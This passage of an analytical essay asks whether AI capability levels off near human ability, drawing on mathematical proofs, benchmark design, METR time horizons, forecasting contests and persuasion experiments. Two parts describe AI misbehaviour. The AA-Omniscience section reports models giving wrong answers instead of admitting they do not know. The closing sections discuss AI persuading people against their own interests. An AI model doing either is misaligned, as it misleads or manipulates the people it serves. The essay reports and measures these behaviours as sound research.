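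The appeal to experience is also open to doubt. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that Lerchner's main target is the idea that AI systems could be conscious. A machine without experiences might still find a concept that works. AlphaGo Zero learned from game results alone to favour corner sequences that were new to professionals. A defender of the barrier can answer that people had already turned Go into symbols by giving the program the board and the rules. That answer is harder to apply to AlphaFold, which learned from measured protein structures. But AlphaFold does only one job, and the barrier concerns general models that learn mostly from text.

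The argument also gives little support to Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that the barrier could hold a single AI at the level of AGI, by which they mean the human median. Human text contains the concepts of Newton, Planck and every specialist who has published, and most adults use very few of them. A model limited to those concepts could still get better at using them. Even if every step of the argument were sound, the ceiling would be somewhere above the best individual, who can master only a small part of what people collectively know.

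### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can run a version of the thought experiment by training a model only on text from before a given date. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to test whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

One of the largest of these date-limited models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

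The researchers tested whether talkie could learn to program, although its training text came from a time before digital computers. They gave it a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, then asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a small share of the problems, and larger models of this kind did better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that it had some understanding of inverse functions, which mathematicians knew long before 1931.

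This result doesn't contradict the abstraction barrier argument, because talkie applied an old concept to new material. But talkie is too weak to count as evidence for the barrier either. It did worse than a model of the same design trained on modern web text, even after the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Part of the reason is that software had to read its training text from scanned pages. In a controlled comparison, models trained on text read this way learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Simple clean-up of the text raised this to about 70 per cent.

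*TimeCapsule* (2026) tested a model trained on nineteenth-century text by asking it about computers. The model linked the word to calculation, then to the statistics of disease and death, and ended up describing an enlarged lung. The paper interprets this as a reasonable inference from the concepts of 1875. But a computer was then a person who did calculations, and an educated reader of the time would have given a better answer, so the failure seems to reflect a weak model more than the limits of Victorian thought.

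A more impressive result would raise the opposite worry, that a misdated document or a modern footnote had added later knowledge to the training text. Despite careful filtering, talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off date suggests a leak. The check is informative only if the model can also answer questions about earlier events, because a model that couldn't answer any of the questions would also appear free of leaks.

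*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove its later knowledge. A project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted the 1911 test with period text, but a failure by any model now available would be weak evidence about what a stronger one could do.

### The mathematical results of late 2026

Solving an open problem is better evidence, because no solution can have leaked into the training data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks such a solution, confirmed by experiment or formal proof, above any rediscovery. Between October and December 2026, AI systems produced several such results in mathematics.

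The most famous example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It implies that prime numbers are spread out as evenly as they can be, in the sense that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by more than roughly √*x* log *x*. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both this proof and a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines passed all of his checks.

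Alpöge supplied the starting point by adapting Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart to the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

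Experts disagree more about whether the proof contains a new idea than about whether it is correct. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, thinks the second is closer to what happened. He sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching further than any person could.

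Zador's percentages are rough, since he says he is not a mathematician and his software assigned steps to fields largely by file name. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says it is too early to know what new ideas the proof contains. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of several AI models, but it relies on 13 statements that it does not itself prove. The Lean files could contain a useful new concept that no one has recognised.

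The new element is easier to identify for the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply for an instant but not for long, so their average size over a period of time is much smaller than their peak. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's model proved this in every dimension by introducing a novel auxiliary partial differential equation, which helped it control the original one. The proof also settles two related conjectures in all dimensions. Three mathematicians had already proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI published the proof and left it to researchers to explain.

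A rotation in ordinary space maps its own axis onto itself. The invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had asked about for decades, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space likewise maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Claude signed the five-page paper presenting the result. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

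Another result contradicted what many researchers expected about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many thought the lowest possible exponent was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models found a faster method and proved that no method could have an exponent below 9/4. When *n* is one million, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹⁸ steps and the new method takes about 3 × 10¹³. Outside researchers have since proved independently that the faster method works.

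OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a belief about how hard certain computing problems are. Engadget notes that hundreds of papers had relied on it. An AI that repeated the most common expert opinion would have been wrong about this and matrix multiplication.

These results rule out a ceiling at average or expert level in mathematics. Leading specialists had worked on most of these problems for decades, and the median adult could not follow the statement of some of them. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. That proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because an expert chose the approach and guided the search. The local smoothing and invariant subspace proofs are stronger evidence, since the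 companies credit the central arguments to their models. The Riemann hypothesis may also have been within human reach, as mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

The results also show that the abstraction barrier doesn't limit AI to the human level in mathematics, whether or not the auxiliary equation and the new operator count as new concepts. If they do, a model trained largely on human text can form new concepts. If they are only clever combinations of old ones, combining old concepts is enough to outperform the best mathematicians.

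### New concepts in empirical science

Genewein and colleagues mention several of the autumn's results and still treat the barrier as an open question. Their remaining concern is concepts that describe the physical world. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, but only observation can show whether a proposed force or disease mechanism exists. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects move slowly, and no simulation can predict a new organism or the long-run weather precisely enough to replace measurement.

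The need for experiments limits the speed of discovery more than its final level. Suppose a biologist spends six months thinking about a problem and six months waiting for cells to grow. A machine that did the thinking instantly would still need six months for the cells, though it might shorten the wait by choosing better experiments and running fewer of them. Human scientists face the same delays, so they don't explain why a machine should stop where humans do.

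There is still little direct evidence that general models can form good concepts from raw measurements. None of the mathematical proofs required measurements. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and the rejected research papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fit that view. AlphaFold shows that a machine can predict nature better than people do, but it didn't give biologists a short law of protein folding comparable to Kepler's ellipse. Zador suggests that AI may produce theories that predict well but are too large for anyone to understand. Such theories would go beyond human concepts, though people might find that hard to recognise.

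If AI found no new physics, that would also be hard to interpret. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that the remaining laws may be too complicated or too hard to test for anyone to find. It therefore recommends testing whether AI systems can find simple theories of artificial worlds with hidden laws and rediscover known theories from historical data. If they could do both but still found nothing new about the real world, part of the obstacle might be the physics itself.

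The supply of old text will continue to limit the historical tests. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but far less text survives from before Newton. Artificial worlds can supply as much data as anyone wants, but a person has to write their hidden laws and would probably use existing human concepts to do so.

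## Where AI now stands in the range of human ability

The proofs of late 2026 put AI ahead of the best mathematicians in one kind of work. To compare AI with people in other work, researchers need tests that people have also taken, and the comparison depends heavily on which people took them. Cunningham notes that on MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. A model that scored 84 per cent was far above the student and slightly below the medallist, either of whom could have served as the "human baseline".

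### How a test can create a false plateau

Many tests use people's answers as the answer key. Suppose doctors label scans as showing a tumour or not, and each label has a chance *e* of being wrong. A model that is right about a share *a* of the scans, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong. Its score is

*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

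If the doctors mislabel 10 per cent of scans, a model that is also right 90 per cent of the time scores 82 per cent against their labels. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time scores about 89, and a perfect one scores 90. Eliminating every mistake adds only eight points, so a chart of the scores would level off even as the model kept improving. A model can score above 90 only by learning the doctors' habitual errors, so a less accurate model could score higher than a perfect one.

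Taking the majority of three independent labels cuts the error in the answer key to 2.8 per cent and raises the perfect model's score to 97.2 per cent, but it doesn't help with errors that the doctors share.

For some tasks, human judgment is the only answer key. Cunningham points out that a sentence means what people take it to mean, and that content moderation usually defines the right decision as the majority vote of human raters or the considered view of a senior employee. A machine can be more consistent than people at such tasks, and it can beat amateurs when experts wrote the key. But it can't understand a sentence better than everyone does, so performance on these tasks plateaus, by definition, at the level of human agreement.

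Scores on tests with correct answers can also level off, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. Games have neither problem, since a stronger player can always win more often.

### How wide the human range is

If the human range is narrow, an improving machine should pass through it quickly. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. People tend to imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two would be almost in the same place, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. A machine that plateaued between them would have to stop within a very small part of that scale.

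AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, looked at how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. The dates in the middle column below are Cunningham's, and the approximate durations come from AI Impacts' histories of each task.

| Task | Machines matched the best people | Time taken to cross the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | About 50 years, from beginner to champion |
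| Go | 2016 | At least 30 years, from beginner to champion |
| Image recognition (the ImageNet test) | 2015 | About 3 years, from an untrained person to a trained one |

Chess and Go suggest that machines don't always move quickly through the range of human ability. The ImageNet figure is less comparable, because it covers only the range from an untrained person to a trained one. The standard human error rate on that test, about 5 per cent, came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who had practised on its 1,000 categories, and not from a search for the people best at the task.

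Yudkowsky and AI Impacts also measured different things. His scale covers the general ability that lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, learn chess at all, while the histories track skill at one game, where years of practice separate a beginner from a champion. Both could be right. The time a machine needs to cross the human range also depends on how fast it improves. Chess computers took 50 years to cross a range, from the 1950s to the 1990s, that might take months with today's spending.

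Slow progress through a wide range of ability isn't a plateau. Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level, but they improved throughout that time and continued to improve afterwards.

### What the latest scores compare

The main tests of late 2026 use very different people as their standard, and one uses none.

| Test | Human comparison | Earlier AI result | Result in late 2026 |
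|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ordinary people without special training | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Experts, who wrote the problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Professional freelancers | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| METR's software tasks | Skilled professionals | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |
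| AA-Omniscience | None | No matching figure | Models guess on 4% to 59% of the questions they can't answer correctly |

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing the claim about average ability. Players have to work out the rules and goal of small game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models could solve almost none. In November, eight months later, the foundation verified a score of 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, which gives one copy of a model plain tools. The same model scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

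FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that software can check. An average adult would score close to zero. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. Scores can hardly rise further, so the test can no longer show whether AI's progress in mathematics is slowing.

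The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, such as architectural drawings and product animations. It measures the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two slightly older leading models.

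A score of roughly 50 per cent would suggest parity with professionals, not half of human ability. If a second freelancer of equal skill redid every project, the new version would be better than the original about half the time, or somewhat more often if ties count. At 41.3 per cent, Fable 5.2 is below parity but well above the median adult, who has never made a product animation. Its failures may still matter a great deal to a client who can't tell in advance which projects will go wrong.

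AA-Omniscience tests whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59 per cent, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so for every 40 questions it missed, it gave about 24 wrong answers and declined about 16 times. An October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 for Gemini 4 Argon.

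Without human results on the same questions, nobody can say whether 59 per cent is worse than an average person's rate. But rates among leading models range from 4 to 59 per cent, which doesn't suggest a common limit. The spread probably has more to do with how each developer rewards guessing.

### Measuring ability in hours of skilled work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, avoids a fixed top score by measuring tasks in time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers time people on each task, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

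*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, and β controls how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half.

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent rate on tasks lasting 27 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the model would fail about 4 per cent of one-minute tasks and complete a third of 16-hour ones.

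METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR likens them to new hires. The median adult could not finish most of these tasks in any amount of time, and so has no place on the scale.

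Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

The method has drawn heavy criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is small and biased, and that the tasks lack the competition, scarce resources and consequential mistakes of real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50 per cent success at software tasks shows neither reliability nor general ability. He is right that nobody would hire a programmer with that success rate, although people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR recorded its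 human testers' success rates and proposes comparing models with those rates. If skilled people complete only 40 per cent of 16-hour tasks, a model that completes 45 per cent outperforms them at that length, even though it falls well short of a fixed 80 per cent standard.

Most of these objections concern the level of the horizon rather than its growth, which is what matters for the plateau question. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. It found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make the human times for those tasks too short and could distort the growth rate as well.

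The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was thus less impressive than it looked. The unevenness can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

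### A plateau forecast and what happened next

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as endless exponential growth. They took 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to their horizons:

*h*(*d*) = γ σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

where *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. An S-curve climbs slowly at first, is steepest at its turning point and then levels off. The fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve.

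The two errors aren't directly comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. The S-curve fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so overestimating a 2-hour horizon by a factor of two counts 576 times as much as overestimating a 5-minute one by the same factor. As a result, the curve mostly describes the last few models.

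The paper's equation also implies a ceiling, because an S-curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which came out on either side of June 2025. The curve must have been near 1 hour 45 minutes at the turning point between them, which puts its ceiling at about three and a half hours.

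Later models went well past that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and Marcus gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours |
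| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

METR had published the first of these before the paper came out. The uncertainty is large, partly because there were few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded the task collection from 170 to 228 in January, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable. Even so, the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 is above the implied ceiling.

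The growth rate is a second test. An S-curve's percentage growth has already fallen by half at the turning point, so doubling should have taken longer and longer after June 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The doubling time found in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which amounts to a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same tenfold pace early in 2026 and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November.

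Ge and colleagues said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own, and their more general point still holds. METR rejects S-curves because their early part looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, the data can't rule out a distant ceiling. Two curves with the same early growth, one levelling off at 100 hours and the other at 1,000, differ by less than 2 per cent when the horizon is 2 hours, which is far below the measurement error.

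The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. Progress can then look exponential for years if a new technique takes off as the last one fades. The base-model curve has some support. OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text they haven't seen, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But the figures have improved again since GPT-5.3, so that plateau was temporary. Five months is too short to judge the second turning point.

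Company data also suggest faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times and that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

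Even if AI had plateaued where the S-curve predicted, the result would have fit poorly with the claim that AI will plateau near average human ability. The predicted plateau was at tasks that take a skilled programmer three and a half hours, which are far beyond the median adult.

### Work that is harder to check

The same METR update included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first task required expert-level work, so a model could fail it and still be far above the average adult.

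METR has also compared people and machines by cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an estimate that the expert contributors need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000 to speed up an already highly optimised version. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and two older ones gained nothing. METR estimates that AI was more cost-effective than the experts only for budgets up to $3,300 at most. Individual models did plateau on this task, but the newer ones made more progress first.

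In records of everyday work inside AI companies, AI succeeds on much shorter tasks than in METR's tests. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on METR tasks of about 4 hours. This is partly because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an employee who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes could therefore take a newcomer well over two hours. Naam argues that a large gap remains and is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

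OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), notes that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

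None of these results shows progress stopping near the average. On checkable tasks in mathematics and software, AI passed expert level with no slowdown that the tests could detect. On freelance projects it is still somewhat below professionals but gaining quickly. On research judgement it is below experts, and the measurements are too recent to show a trend. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date.

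AI is still worse than most adults at some things they find easy. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. If AI levels off near the human average anywhere, understanding plain requests is a likely place, because most adults are already close to the top of the human range and the person making the request decides what counts as a correct answer.

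## Tasks where even perfect skill gains little

Some tasks leave so little room for skill that AI would perform about as well as trained people, however capable it became and whatever data it was trained on. For example, no person or machine can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so the median adult does as well as the best expert or any possible AI.

### How chance limits every forecaster

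Skill helps more in forecasting world events than in calling coin tosses, but less than in chess. Forecasters state a probability for each event, and the most common way to grade them is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

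Suppose an event has a true probability of *p* and a forecaster says *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster's error contributes (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* = *p*, while chance contributes *p*(1 − *p*) whatever the forecaster says. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 expects 0.22, only 0.01 more despite being off by ten percentage points.

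The "true probability" depends on what a forecaster could find out, though. Suppose half of the events that look 70 per cent likely really have a 90 per cent chance, and the other half a 50 per cent chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart has an expected score of 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17, while one who can't has an expected score of 0.21. The chance term limits every forecaster only when no further information would help.

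Large differences in skill also look small on this scale. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites reference scores of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The leading models in that comparison, from 2024, scored between 0.122 and 0.136.

But a small difference in accuracy can be worth a lot. Suppose a contract on a betting market costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 70 per cent. The market's error adds only 0.01 to its expected Brier score, but a forecaster who knows the true chance can expect a profit of 10 cents per contract.

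### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that such limits will keep AI near human level in some important areas. They think few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where machines win easily because humans are slow. In many other tasks, they expect chance to cause a high "irreducible error," and they believe people are already close to that limit.

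Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions as part of a wider case for treating AI as a controllable tool. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that the predictions are imprecise, because they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

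*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. So far, there is much stronger evidence against the claims about persuasion than against those about forecasting.

### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their track records. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round from early 2026, in which ten Pros and the AI systems answered the same 99 questions, on topics such as the American petrol price in April. The Pros had three days to discuss and answer each question, and the AI systems couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best AI systems by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared ones wouldn't affect the choice. It combined each group's answers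 into a team forecast, usually by taking the median.

On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(*a*/*h*), where *a* and *h* are the probabilities that the AI team and the human team (the Pros) gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores since 2024. The last column below converts each average into the probability the AI team would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 70 per cent.

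| Round | AI team's average score | AI forecast where the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four rounds but in neither of the last two. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

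The near-tie fits the prediction, but 99 questions are too few to show that both teams were close to the limit. If every event had a 70 per cent chance, a perfect team would lead a team that always said 60 per cent by only about 2.2 points on this scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring round ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. The result is therefore consistent with either team being perfect and the other being wrong by ten percentage points on every question.

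ForecastBench, a larger test, also points to a tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the start-up Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, so they are harder to answer by looking up past data.

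The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

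Two forecasters can also tie because they share information. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August clearly beat that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Two forecasters who stay near the same price will get similar scores even if a much better forecast is possible.

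In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the forecasts extended only about four months ahead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company and says he changed his mind partly because models had started solving open mathematical problems.

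AI also seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these in a test about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts still believed that AI was behind top superforecasters on such questions. The unpredictability of events can't explain that gap, since superforecasters face it too.

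The prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI has caught up with teams of trained people but hasn't clearly passed them. The reason given for it, that the best human forecasts are already close to the limit, has much less support. Nobody has shown this, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that nobody knows where the limit lies for social events. Skill clearly matters well above the ordinary level. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters were as good at picking out what would happen 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were at 60 days.

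### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion has a limit because some people won't change their minds whatever anyone says. If trained persuaders were already close to that limit, a more capable AI could do only slightly better.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each shift with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

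| Persuader | Average shift toward the assigned position |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
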